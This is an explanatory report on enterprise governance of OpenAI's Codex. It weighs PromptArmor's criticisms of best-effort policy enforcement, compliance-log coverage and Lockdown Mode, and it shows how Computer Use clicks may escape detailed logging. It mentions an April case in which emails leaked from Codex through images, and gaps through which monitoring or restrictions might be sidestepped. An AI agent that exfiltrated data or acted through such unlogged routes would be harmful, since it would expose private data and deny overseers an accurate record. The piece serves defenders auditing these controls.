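PromptArmor's most serious criticism is that Codex applies requirements only on a "best-effort" basis. OpenAI's June documentation uses the same phrase for requirements from its servers. It says Codex looks for a valid saved copy, then tries to download a new one, and continues without those requirements if that fails. During a service outage, an employee might therefore be able to use Computer Use or Full Access despite the company's ban.

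The software may be stricter than its documentation. In late February, OpenAI's programmers changed Codex's open-source code under the title "Make cloud_requirements fail close", which suggests that Codex should stop if it can't load the requirements. If that change remained in place, the criticism and the documentation behind it were already out of date in May. OpenAI's November guide doesn't settle the question. Employers can reduce the risk by also installing the basic limits through device-management software, which doesn't depend on Codex downloading the requirements.

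The second criticism concerns the Compliance API, which lets organizations export records for audits. PromptArmor wrote that it didn't cover Codex on employees' own computers, and quoted OpenAI as saying so. Other sources suggest that this was wrong or already outdated:

- *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (2026), a guide from April, explains that the API includes Codex sessions in which the user signed in with ChatGPT, but not those that used an API key. Records last up to 30 days.
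- On 8 May, OpenAI wrote that signing in through its workspace made its staff's Codex activity available in the compliance logs.
- OpenAI's *Governance*, from June, lists prompts, responses, users, times and models among the records, with no exception for local use.
- Datadog's *OpenAI Codex*, documentation from a monitoring company, describes hourly collection of these records in August. They can identify the user and the version of Codex, such as the app or terminal.

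The broad criticism therefore no longer seems to hold. Sessions that use an API key may still be missing from the records, and automated jobs often use such keys. Employers that need complete records should require staff to sign in with ChatGPT. OpenAI says the compliance logs are available to Enterprise and Edu customers, so a company on the Business plan may not have them.

PromptArmor's third criticism, that Lockdown Mode doesn't protect Codex, still holds. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated in December, states that the setting "does not affect network access in Codex". It limits ChatGPT to stored web pages and turns off several features through which private data could leak. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for Enterprise and similar plans on 13 February, earlier than the 29 April date in PromptArmor's guide. OpenAI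 extended it to personal accounts in June.

Lockdown Mode also restricts images in ChatGPT's answers; emails leaked from Codex through such images in April. An employer can approximate the mode in Codex by limiting web search to cached results, letting commands reach only a short list of domains, and turning off Computer Use, Browser Use and most connected apps. Of these measures, only disconnecting the mailbox would clearly have stopped the April leak.

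### What the logs show about a click

The June list of compliance records doesn't include individual clicks or commands. For more detail, a company can have Codex export logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. This export is off by default. OpenAI lists events for approval decisions and tool results, but no separate event for a click.

A click may still appear as a tool result. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use Codex's Computer Use, describes the feature in its documentation as running through a plugin and an MCP server. OpenAI's documentation gives no sample log for Computer Use, so the right-hand column here is an inference from how the feature works:

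| | Command | Click in a desktop app |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Probably the command and its details | Probably the "click" tool and a numbered button |
| Approval | Whether the user or a setting allowed it | Perhaps the approval of the app, but not of each click |
| Result | Success or failure, and part of the output | Perhaps success or failure, and some text from the screen |
| Network | Allowed and blocked connections, if the proxy is on | No record from Codex's proxy, because the app makes the connection |

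If Codex uploads a customer list with a command, an investigator may be able to see the file's name and destination. If it uploads the list by clicking "Submit" in a browser, the log might show only a successful click on button 14, and the investigator would have to work out what happened from nearby entries or the website's own records. Any screen text in the log could also contain customers' details, so the company would have another sensitive copy to protect.

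Staff may be able to turn off the export during a session, because its settings are managed defaults. PromptArmor recommends adding a compulsory hook script. OpenAI's example hook checks shell commands, and it isn't clear that a hook can also record Computer Use. Employers have to install the script themselves and should test whether it records clicks.

Since September, administrators have also had a record of changes made through Codex's policy page, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. This could help an investigator find out who allowed an app and when. To learn what Codex did in the app, the company may still need the app's own records, such as a mail server's list of sent messages.
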